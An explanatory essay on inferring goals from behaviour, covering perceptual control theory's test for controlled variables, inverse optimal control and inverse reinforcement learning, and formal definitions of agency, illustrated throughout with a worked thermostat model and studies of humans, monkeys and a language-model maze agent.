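People can tell an experimenter what they are controlling, but Marken's demonstrations suggest that they may be wrong. In the online demonstration *Just Following Instructions*, Marken (2017) asks the participant to use the mouse to keep a coloured disc about a quarter of an inch across while the computer keeps changing its size. Six grey discs surround the coloured one. They stay the same size in one phase of the trial and grow and shrink in the other. In Marken's example, control of the coloured disc was nearly three times as accurate while the grey discs stayed constant.

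The coloured disc grew when the grey discs grew and shrank when they shrank, as it would if the participant were controlling its size relative to theirs. Distraction by the grey discs would not explain why the errors went in that direction. While the grey discs stayed constant, controlling relative size and controlling actual size were the same task, so that phase alone couldn't have shown which one the participant was doing. The published result is a single example run on a web page and gives little evidence of how people vary, but anyone can repeat the demonstration.

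Observers do badly when they have to guess the controlled variable themselves. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) filmed two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen in one loop of a knotted rubber band. The demonstrator moved one pen freely. The volunteer was told to keep the knot over a dot on the board, which meant moving the other pen in the opposite direction. Viewers watched a 32-second video and wrote down what they thought the volunteer had been told to do.

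None of the 102 visitors in the original study, which ran at university open days, gave the right answer. In an online version whose description mentioned the knot, 26 of the 203 people new to the demonstration got it right. The wrong answers included drawing boxing kangaroos, drawing a map of Crete, copying the demonstrator and doing the opposite. When the experimenters later suggested the correct answer, most participants in both studies rated it as likely.

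Willett and colleagues then tried directing people's attention. Five of the 40 people told to watch the knot gave the right answer, as did four of the 39 told to watch the volunteer's pen. The researchers concluded that inattention was probably not the cause. But a moderate benefit could go undetected in groups this small, and the people told to watch the knot rated the time they spent looking at it at only 4.8 out of 10, about the same as their rating for the pen.

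The researchers built a simulated volunteer to show that keeping the knot over the dot was enough to explain the drawing. It sensed only the knot's horizontal and vertical distance from the dot, and they fitted six parameters to the film. Its pen movements accounted for 97% of the variance in the real volunteer's, and it drew the same kangaroos without any representation of a picture. The fit was closest when the simulated volunteer kept the knot slightly to one side of the dot. Willett and colleagues attributed this to the real volunteer's viewing angle, from which the knot would have looked aligned when it wasn't. That is plausible, but they inferred the offset from the same film they were trying to explain.

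The simulation is good evidence that the volunteer was not trying to draw kangaroos, but much weaker evidence against the answer that the volunteer was doing the opposite of the demonstrator. With two similar rubber bands, mirroring the demonstrator's pen around the dot produces the same movements as keeping the knot over the dot. Willett and colleagues know which of these the volunteer was doing because they know the instructions, but the video gave viewers almost no way to find out. If the demonstrator's half of the band were twice as stiff, the volunteer would have to move roughly twice as far as the demonstrator to keep the knot still, while someone who was only mirroring would let it drift. The study therefore combines two kinds of failure: some viewers missed a variable that was visibly steady, and others chose between descriptions that the video could hardly separate.

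Simulation is also useful when a participant has no way of opposing the disturbance. Suppose a person keeps a cursor level with a moving target to one side of it. The person may be controlling the vertical gap between the cursor and target or the angle of the line that joins them. A vertical gap of 1 cm makes an angle of about 11 degrees when the two are 5 cm apart, but only about 3 degrees when they are 20 cm apart. A simulated controller of the angle would therefore let the cursor stray further as the separation grew, while a controller of the gap would not. The experimenter can run both models at several separations and see which one loses accuracy in the same way as the person. But a person might also control the gap and see it less clearly when the cursor and target are far apart, and a gap model that included this blurring could produce the same loss of accuracy.

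### Criticism of the theory

Some critics argue that the Test for the Controlled Variable adds nothing to ordinary experiments. They say an experimenter could put a heater near the thermostat's sensor, watch the furnace turn down, and conclude that the thermostat controls temperature. Marken replies that a device controlling something else, such as humidity, could show the same relationship.

The lamp example supports Marken up to a point. If the outdoors warms from 0 to 5 °C, the heater's output falls from 1.9 to 1.425 °C per hour, just as it does with the lamp. An experimenter who recorded only the output would see no difference, but one who also measured the room would find it at 19.25 °C in one case and 14.25 °C in the other. Ordinary experimental method, however, allows an experimenter to measure the room. Kennaway, who is at least as pessimistic as Marken about passive correlations,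 accepts that interventions can recover the true causal relationships. The test is itself an intervention, though it is unusual in what it measures and in treating a negative result as success. It is therefore hard to accept Marken's claim that psychologists can no more combine the two approaches than they can combine a round earth with a flat one.

Marken also calls Powers's tracking result perhaps the closest thing psychology has to the Michelson–Morley experiment, which undermined the idea of an ether in physics. The problem is not new, at least in causal inference. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a set of exercises that began in a university class, describes its point as "familiar to those in the field".

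The theory's wider claim, that behaviour in general is the control of perception, has much less support than the test does. Marken reports that research using these methods typically accounts for over 96% of the variance in behaviour, whereas conventional psychology experiments rarely account for more than 30%. But participants in a tracking task are told to control something and have little else to do, so a control model should fit well. Marken acknowledged that the tracking results may not seem relevant beyond tasks of this kind. One group of researchers tried to go beyond tracking by treating descriptive words as disturbances and predicting which ones people would reject as inconsistent with their self-image. Their predictions were very accurate, but a person who answered honestly would reject the same words. According to Marken, researchers in 2009 had still not carried out the appropriate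 tests to determine which visual quantity people control when they run to catch a ball.

The test can still be used on a thermostat or any other device. It needs only a candidate variable and a way to disturb that variable, and the result can be negative.

### Where the test stops

The test cannot distinguish between variables that every available disturbance changes together. The thermostat's sensor produces a voltage, and an experimenter who is not allowed to open the case can't change the voltage without also changing the sensor's temperature, so the test can't show which of the two the thermostat controls. Opening the case would help, but no disturbance could separate some other pairs, such as the sensor's temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes. It becomes more serious when two quantities stop varying together only in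 conditions that the experimenter cannot create or has no reason to try.

Disturbances that are too large overwhelm the controller and make a controlled variable look uncontrolled. The test is meant for disturbances the controller can counteract, and the experimenter may not know in advance how large those can be. Larger disturbances can still be informative. When Rowe's driver has the pedal on the floor and the car slows on a steep hill, the passenger finally sees that hills affect speed.

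Goals can be nested. Willett and colleagues point out that pulling on the rubber band was a lower goal that served keeping the knot over the dot, which in turn served the higher goal of following instructions. In perceptual control theory, higher loops should be slower, since they work by changing the reference values of the loops below. In the lamp example, suppose a resident comes home, finds it is 14.25 °C and turns the dial up until the room feels normal again. With the dial at 25, the room returns to 19 °C and the sensor reads 24. An experimenter who measured in the afternoon would have found the reading steady and the room cold. By the next morning, the room is back at its old temperature and the reading has risen by the full 5 °C. Both results are correct, but the first describes the thermostat and the second describes the thermostat and the resident together, so an experimenter has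 to decide which system to test and for how long.

Finally, the test can only accept or reject a variable that someone has thought of. The knot in the rubber band stayed nearly still while the demonstrator pulled on the band, so viewers of the video could see that the disturbance had little effect. Very few worked out the answer themselves, though most found it believable when they heard it. Even a correct guess may not reveal the mechanism. Kennaway notes that it is easy to show that mammals keep their deep body temperature steady, but harder to find out how they sense it.

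## Working back from a control law to an objective

Suppose the observer has used the experiments with lamps and weather to learn the thermostat's exact control law, including its gain of 1.9. The observer still doesn't know what purpose that gain serves. A higher gain would make the room recover sooner from an open window, but the heater would have to work harder. If the gain is a compromise between fast recovery and low heater effort, the relative weights given to them define an objective. Engineers usually start with an objective and calculate the control law. They call the reverse calculation inverse optimal control, and machine learning researchers have their own version, inverse reinforcement learning.

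### Kalman's problem

An engineer designing an optimal controller first chooses a cost, such as the square of the error plus the square of the control effort, added up over time, and then derives the control law that minimises it. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, pointed out that it is very hard to say which cost is right. They quoted two engineers who had tried one cost after another until the controller looked good. A cost chosen this way is partly a means of adjusting the design, and the real criterion is the engineers' own judgement.

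Rudolf Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding every cost for which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for a restricted class of cases. The system and the control law were both linear and unchanging, there was only one control variable, and the controller could measure the system's whole state. The costs were quadratic, which means built from squares and products of the variables. Kalman studied the problem because it might reveal properties that all optimal control laws share, a reason Obermayer and Muckler quote.

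### A family of costs for the thermostat

The thermostat model satisfies all of Kalman's restrictions, so the calculation is short. Let x be the room's deviation from its settled temperature and u the heater's deviation from its settled output. On a day at freezing point, the settled values are 19 °C and 1.9 °C per hour. While the weather holds, the model becomes

dx/dt = −0.1x + u

u = −1.9x

Suppose the thermostat is minimising a cost of the form

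∫(qx² + 2cxu + u²)dt

Here q is the weight on temperature deviation relative to heating effort. The u² term needs no weight of its own, because multiplying the whole objective by a positive number would not change which control law is best. When c is positive, the middle term reduces the penalty for extra heating while the room is too cold and for reduced heating while it is too warm.

Write px² for the lowest total cost that any controller can achieve if it starts from a deviation of x and has to bring the room back to its settled temperature. At each moment, the best controller minimises the cost it is incurring plus the rate of change of the cost still to come, and the minimum of this sum is zero:

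min over u of [qx² + 2cxu + u² + 2px(−0.1x + u)] = 0

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −(c + p)x, so the best gain is c + p. For the thermostat this has to equal 1.9, which means p = 1.9 − c. Putting u = −1.9x back into the equation gives q = 1.9² + 0.2p, and therefore

q = 3.99 − 0.2c

Every pair of values on this line with c ≤ 1.9 makes the thermostat's control law optimal. (With a larger c, the lowest total cost would be negative, so the controller would profit from starting in a cold room.)

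The costs in this family look very different. At c = 0 the cost is 3.99x² + u², which trades warmth against effort. A heating engineer might write down a cost like this, and we call it the comfort cost. At c = 1.9 the cost is 3.61x² + 3.8xu + u² = (u + 1.9x)², which is zero whenever the heater follows its rule and positive whenever it doesn't, whatever happens to the room. We call this the rule cost.

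The table compares three controllers that start with the room 1 degree away from its settled temperature.

| Gain | Total comfort cost | Total rule cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.9 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.97 | 0.07 |

The two totals always differ by 1.9. Since u = dx/dt + 0.1x in this room, 2xu equals the rate of change of x² plus 0.2x². Over a whole run that ends at the settled temperature, the middle term of the cost therefore adds 0.2c times the accumulated x² and subtracts c times the square of the starting deviation. Lowering q by 0.2c cancels the addition and leaves only the subtraction, which depends on where the room started and not on anything the controller does. All controllers in this room therefore rank in the same order under the comfort cost and the rule cost, and nobody could tell from a record of this thermostat, or any other in this room, which of the two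 it was minimising.

### Laws that no sensible cost explains

Kalman's central theorem is that a stable control law is optimal for some cost of this type if and only if its return difference has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency. For the thermostat, this magnitude is the factor by which feedback reduces the effect of a disturbance at a given frequency. It is 20 for very slow changes in the weather, the same factor as before, and about 7 for the daily temperature cycle. For very rapid disturbances it approaches 1 from above, so the thermostat meets the condition.

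A miswired heater that adds 0.05 °C per hour for every degree by which the room is too warm, so that u = 0.05x, would fail this test. The leak still returns the room to its settled temperature, but only half as fast as it would without the heater, and a lasting change in the weather changes the room's temperature twice as much. The return difference for slow disturbances is therefore 0.5. With c = 0, the only value of q that fits is −0.0075, which would make discomfort a benefit. An observer could conclude from this behaviour that the heater is not trading warmth against effort.

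That conclusion holds only if the middle term is absent. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost may include a product of state and control, every linear system whose feedback depends only on its present state is optimal for some quadratic cost. The miswired heater, for example, is optimal for (u − 0.05x)². Obermayer and Muckler had already warned that a suitable loss function can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one. They accepted Kalman's restrictions because control engineers would call a system that met them excellent. This is a sensible way to choose designs, but it means that the goal an observer infers depends largely on which costs are permitted.

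Even sensible costs can be hard to tell apart when they are not quadratic. Obermayer and Muckler cite a 1958 result about predicting signals with Gaussian (bell-curve) variation. The predictor that minimises the average squared error also does best under any other cost that rises with the size of the error and treats errors in both directions alike. Someone studying such a predictor could not tell whether its designer cared much more about large errors than small ones.

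### Changing the room

Someone now strips out the insulation, so that heat escapes five times as fast. Measured from the new settled values, the room obeys dx/dt = −0.5x + u. Repeating the calculation shows that the best gain k now satisfies

k² + k = q + c

The costs that agreed in the original room no longer agree:

| Cost | q | c | Best gain, original room | Best gain, leaky room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
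| Comfort cost | 3.99 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.56 |
| Intermediate cost | 3.79 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.74 |
| Rule cost | 3.61 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A controller that minimised the comfort cost would react less strongly in the leaky room, because the leak removes each deviation faster and extra heating achieves less. If a controller recalculated its gain for every room, two rooms would be enough to find its objective within this family. The original room gives q + 0.2c = 3.99 and the leaky room gives a value for q + c, which together determine q and c.

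The real thermostat's gain stays at 1.9 because its circuit cannot change it. This arithmetic gives the rule cost as the thermostat's objective, which is correct but only restates the control law as a cost.

A defender of the comfort cost could reply that an engineer chose 1.9 by minimising comfort cost in the original house, and that nobody has redone the calculation since. This may well be true, and it would explain why the gain is 1.9 and not 3. But the comfort cost would then describe how the engineer selected the thermostat, which would itself keep using 1.9 in a house where another gain was better. In the leaky room, a gain of 1.9 raises the total comfort cost only about 1.5% above the minimum, so an observer has to measure the gain, rather than just the thermostat's performance, to tell the costs apart.

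All these costs measure deviations from wherever the room settles, so they do not show whether the thermostat is aiming at 19 or 20 °C. The room misses the dial setting by half a degree or a full degree, and a deliberate trade-off between reaching 20 °C and saving heat does not explain this, at least under costs of the kind considered here. On a freezing day, such a trade-off would minimise the long-run average of q(T − 20)² + h², where T is the room temperature and h the heater's full output. Setting q to 3.99 gives the observed gain, but the best place to settle is then 19.95 °C. Setting q to 0.19 gives the observed temperature of 19 °C, but the best gain is then only about 0.35. No value of q gives both. Adding a cross term, 2c(T − 20)h, allows a match only at c = 1.9, which is the rule cost again.

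### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy, or from recorded examples of it.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, because no policy can do better than any other. An algorithm for this problem therefore needs a way to choose among the rewards that fit. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first such algorithms in 2000. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes it as picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, for which the margin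 is zero. But Ng and Russell supplied the preference for a wide margin themselves, and the recorded behaviour would be the same without it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also report Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's (2016) classification of the reasons a reward may not be identifiable, meaning uniquely determined by the data under stated assumptions. Some rewards differ only in scale or by an added constant, which is harmless because they rank everything in the same order. Others lead to the same behaviour in the environments the observer has seen but to different behaviour elsewhere, as the comfort cost and the rule cost do. To distinguish these, Amin and Singh propose watching the agent act optimally in a class of environments that covers all the ways actions might lead to new states. The leaky room is a very small experiment of this type.

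*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the demanding conditions this remedy requires. The agent must see the full state of its environment, maximise its utility optimally, and carry this over perfectly to every new environment. The observer must be free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The conditions also fail for the thermostat under the comfort cost, because it does not adjust its gain to the leaky room.

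Arghal and colleagues designed environments to study the behaviour of an agent that is good but not optimal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to move through a text maze one step at a time until it reached a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs. These runs can't show whether the model sought the key only to open the door, because an agent that also valued keys for their own sake would have behaved the same way.

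The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When they placed a useless key on one of two equally good routes, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. An agent that valued keys highly would have taken the key far more often than 17% of the time, while an agent that always took the shortest route would not have made a detour for it. An observer could explain the behaviour by assigning the key a small positive reward, or equally well by saying that the model wants only to reach the goal square and that keys sometimes distract it, perhaps because keys in mazes are usually worth having.

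The model's mistakes raise the same problem even when there are no keys. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. An observer who assumes that the agent acts optimally must treat every wrong turn as evidence of some reward for going that way. A much more plausible explanation is that larger mazes are harder, but this requires a view about the agent's abilities as well as its goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even an optimal agent's behaviour only partly determines what it will do in new environments.

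### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by two unknowns, its reward function R and its planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p, given R, produces the observed policy. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so further observation cannot help.

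Their first theorem is that any reward fits any policy. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward it receives. They then construct three particularly simple planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate. The first three rows of the table show these pairs for the thermostat, and the other two show the comfort cost and its opposite.

| Planner | Reward |
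|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and sets h = 1.9(20 − T) | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the rule, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the rule, 0 for anything else |
| Finds the law with the lowest total comfort cost in the original room | Comfort, less the price of effort |
| Does the reverse of what its reward recommends | Discomfort and effort |

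The last row describes a thermostat whose goal is an uncomfortable room and which always chooses the worst action for that goal. In the original room, it behaves exactly like a thermostat whose goal is a comfortable room and which always chooses the best action. The reward for following the rule is similar to the rule cost, but it penalises all departures from the rule equally.

These pairs are a more serious obstacle than the family of costs, because observing the thermostat in a second room does not rule them out. In the leaky room, the comfort cost gives the wrong gain only if we assume the thermostat finds the best one. If the planner instead always applies the solution for the original room, the comfort cost fits the leaky room too. An observer who is free to choose the planner can explain any response in any room.

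Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper can do when it tries to act on an agent's preferences without knowing the agent's reward. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward. Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

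### Whether simplicity can choose

The usual response to such results is to prefer simpler explanations. One might expect a good measure of simplicity to penalise a planner that ignores its reward, because such a planner seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this expectation using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

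Their argument starts from the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the agent. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and this takes only a few extra instructions. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, either by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its reward or by writing a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does. A program for each degenerate pair is therefore only slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair, so in any reasonable programming language the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also adds very little, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

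Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the intended pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of what the agent wants and where it goes wrong. Their main reason is that a fair account of a human being contains a lot of information about biases. In an experiment on anchoring, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people offered for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also differ in how they judge behaviour. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A fair account would therefore also have to include facts about the person making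 the judgement.

The intended pair is therefore likely to be complicated, but a human's policy is complicated too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might calculate what the person wants and how they go about getting it. Then even the planner that ignores its reward would contain the intended planner and reward, and the intended pair would be as simple as any other.

The answer probably depends on the controller. The thermostat's rule fits on one line, and adding a comfort cost and a procedure for minimising it can only make the description longer. For a chess engine that searches, a list of its moves in every possible position would be astronomically long. The shortest description of its play is very likely the program itself, including its search and its evaluation of positions. Simplicity would then give no reason to prefer a degenerate pair. People presumably resemble the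 chess engine more than the thermostat, but nobody has shown how closely.

The reversed pair remains a problem even for the chess engine. A strict preference for the shortest program doesn't reliably exclude it, even though its two minus signs take up some space, because program lengths depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a difference of 10 bits would count for a factor of about 1,000, but an observer who trusted that margin would be relying heavily on the choice of language.

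### Assumptions about rationality

Most practical methods avoid these problems by assuming something about the planner. The standard assumption is noisy rationality, under which the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value. An action worth 1 unit more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely. This assumption excludes the reversed pair, since a noisily rational agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones. It also lets the observer treat an occasional wrong turn in a maze as a slip.

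Armstrong and Mindermann accept that noisy rationality explains several sets of human data better than perfect rationality does. The assumption of noisy rationality fails when errors are systematic, because the observer then mistakes a repeated error for a preference. The thermostat makes a systematic error by keeping the room about 1 °C below its dial setting. An observer who treated the variation in room temperature as noise would infer a target of 19 °C, and a longer record would make the observer more confident. An engineer with the same record would infer a target of 20 °C, because someone who knows how thermostats are built would recognise the shortfall as normal for a proportional controller.

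Other researchers have built particular errors into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This is a clear improvement when the list of biases is right. Another method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to fit systematic errors. It still depends on the true planner being fairly close to the starting point.

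People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation alone. An observer can therefore still infer a goal, but should state these assumptions along with it.

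### People and monkeys balancing a cursor

Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, show how far an experiment can get with assumptions of this sort. Participants moved one hand from side to side to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for 6 seconds. The cursor obeyed

dx/dt = λ(x + p)

where x is the cursor's position, p here is the position of the hand, and λ sets the difficulty. If the cursor is to the right of centre, it accelerates to the right unless the hand moves to the left. To stop it, the hand has to be exactly as far to the left as the cursor is to the right. Nothing in the task requires the cursor to be in the middle of the screen.

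The researchers noticed two styles of play. In some trials the cursor kept swinging back through the centre, while in others it drifted slowly or stayed still off to one side. They proposed a separate objective for each style. Position control minimises the cursor's squared distance from the centre plus effort, while velocity control minimises its squared speed plus effort. They then built a simulated player for each objective, with noise and a 50-millisecond delay in what it sensed, and calculated the best control law for each player.

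The simulated players succeeded about equally often whatever their objective, but the size of the cursor's movements distinguished the objectives. The cursor stayed closer to the centre but moved faster under position control than under velocity control. Changing the noise, the delay or the penalty on effort in the simulations did not reproduce this difference.

To check the method, the researchers told six people to keep the cursor at the centre of the screen and another six to keep it still anywhere on the screen. The two groups differed in the way the simulations predicted. The researchers also trained a classifier on simulated trials alone. On new simulated trials, it misclassified position control as velocity control 6.2% of the time and velocity control as position control 5.5% of the time. When applied to the 12 people, its average classification for each person matched the instruction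 they had been given.

They then applied the classifier to subjects whose control objectives were unknown: six people told only to avoid failing, and two monkeys from an earlier study. It classified some of the people as relying mainly on position control and others on velocity control. Monkey I seemed to prefer velocity control, and Monkey J most likely used position control.

The check against known instructions makes this stronger evidence than a good fit would be. Willett and colleagues' simulated volunteer, for example, fitted the film of the rubber band very well, but they had adjusted it to that film. Sadeghi and colleagues' classifier had never been trained on a real trial, but it could choose only between the two objectives they had given it. A monkey minimising something else would still have received a score between them. Sadeghi and colleagues considered acceleration as another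 candidate but thought position and velocity were more directly related to the task. They said they were not claiming to have found a "ground truth".

The classifier also labelled a trial as uncertain unless it gave one of the objectives a probability above 95%, and a large number of real trials were uncertain by this standard. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that participants may have mixed the two strategies or switched between them. If so, many of a monkey's trials may have no single objective to identify. In further simulations, the two objectives were easier to tell apart when the cursor started at a random distance from the centre, because only position control gives the player a reason to bring it back to the centre. The researchers left it to future studies to try this experiment with people and monkeys.

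## Deciding whether a goal description is warranted

Sadeghi and colleagues' classifier could label a trial as position control, velocity control or uncertain, but it had no label for a player without an objective. If a machine had moved the hand according to a fixed table, the classifier would still have scored the movement for position and velocity control. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it finds a reward for any behaviour it is given. An observer therefore needs some other reason to describe a controller by a goal. A sceptic might say there is no such reason for the thermostat, because h = 1.9(20 − T) already predicts everything the heater will do.

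### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential practical answer. To predict what a system will do, an observer can take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics to its parts, or take the intentional stance, crediting the system with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever is rational given them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) summarises his proposal as saying that we should interpret a system as an agent if the intentional stance gives better predictions than the physical stance. Saving effort is also a reason to take the intentional stance, since nobody could work out a commuter's route from the motion of atoms.

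*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples: a falling stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The paper treats it as a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the game-playing computer, the paper uses AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but it is very easy to say that the network wants to win.

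Dennett also pointed out how little the thermostat's goal contains. The same device could regulate the water level in a tub or the speed of a car if connected differently, so nothing in it is specifically about rooms or warmth.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a system is an agent just because it is useful to describe it as one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook among the works that count simple feedback systems as agents. They also cite the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, who hold that a thermostat may behave in some ways as if it were an agent but is not one. McGregor and colleagues study "as-if" agency, meaning the ways in which a system's behaviour matches what a theory of rationality would prescribe. They leave open whether a true agent needs anything more, which an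 observer could hardly settle from behaviour alone.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. The observer records a system's inputs and outputs at each step. A device explanation is a rule that gives the next output from the earlier inputs and outputs. An agent explanation is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for that goal and makes mistakes at some fixed rate. Every explanation gives the record a probability, and a weighted average over all the explanations of one kind gives a single figure for that kind. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

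P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move based on the previous move and whatever is in the cell ahead, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of explanation assigned to the path. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

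| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The slow path to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because a simple reactive rule explains it even worse than clumsy pursuit does.

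The last two rows show how much the result depends on which explanations the observer allows. The agent figure of 30.3 comes from a model in which agents can switch goals. Without switching, the figure rises to 92.1 and the device explanation scores better. For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, which means only that the device explanation scored slightly better than the agent explanation. A model that gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either.

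Both explanations can predict the thermostat's record perfectly, and the result then depends entirely on their starting weights. One of the weightings that Orseau and colleagues consider is the simplicity prior from the previous section. Under that prior, if the rule took 3 bits fewer to write down than the goal, the odds would be 8 to 1 in favour of calling the thermostat a device, and more data would not change them.

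Orseau and colleagues' more general version, which considers every possible computer program, has a further difficulty. Some of the device programs contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. They consider penalising programs for their running time, but then everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the planning calculations in agent explanations. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, such as counting the length of the goal twice. This correction may be sensible, but the behaviour doesn't determine how large it should be.

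### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises the method of Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does. The method could therefore mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because no other rock would reduce the flow of water more. The paper also points out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has such a short description that attributing a goal to the system cannot shorten it.

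Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size in a wider pipe, so it is not an agent by this definition. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

To apply the definition, an experimenter lists the relevant variables and the rule by which each depends on its causes. The experimenter then changes one rule at a time, in a way the system can detect, and checks whether the system's decision rule changes too. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets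 the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen side only 25% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, should now go left.

The method also separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The method produces a diagram that marks which variables are decisions and which are their objectives. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including the strong one that every agent responds optimally to every change.

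They apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. In the model from the earlier sections, suppose the thermostat runs a heat pump, which can heat or cool, and an electrician connects it backwards. On a freezing day with the room at 19 °C, the thermostat calls for 1.9 °C per hour of heating, but the pump cools the room at that rate instead. The room is also losing 1.9 °C per hour to the outdoors, so it cools at 3.8 °C per hour. As the room gets colder, the thermostat calls for more heat and the pump cools harder. After an hour the room is at about 8 °C.

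The reversed pump and the heat loss would balance only at about 21.1 °C. Let x be the room's deviation from that temperature. The thermostat still follows u = −1.9x, but the pump now has the opposite effect, so

dx/dt = −0.1x + 1.9x = 1.8x

and any deviation doubles about every 23 minutes. A system that adapted to the effects of its actions would switch to u = 1.9x. The deviation would then obey dx/dt = −2x and die away as quickly as it did before the electrician's mistake.

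Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent because it does not adapt. They add that designers who knew about the altered heater would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does meet the definition. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy, because nothing changes the policy after training. This fits the earlier finding that the comfort cost could explain why an engineer chose a gain of 1.9 but not why the thermostat kept that gain in a leaky house.

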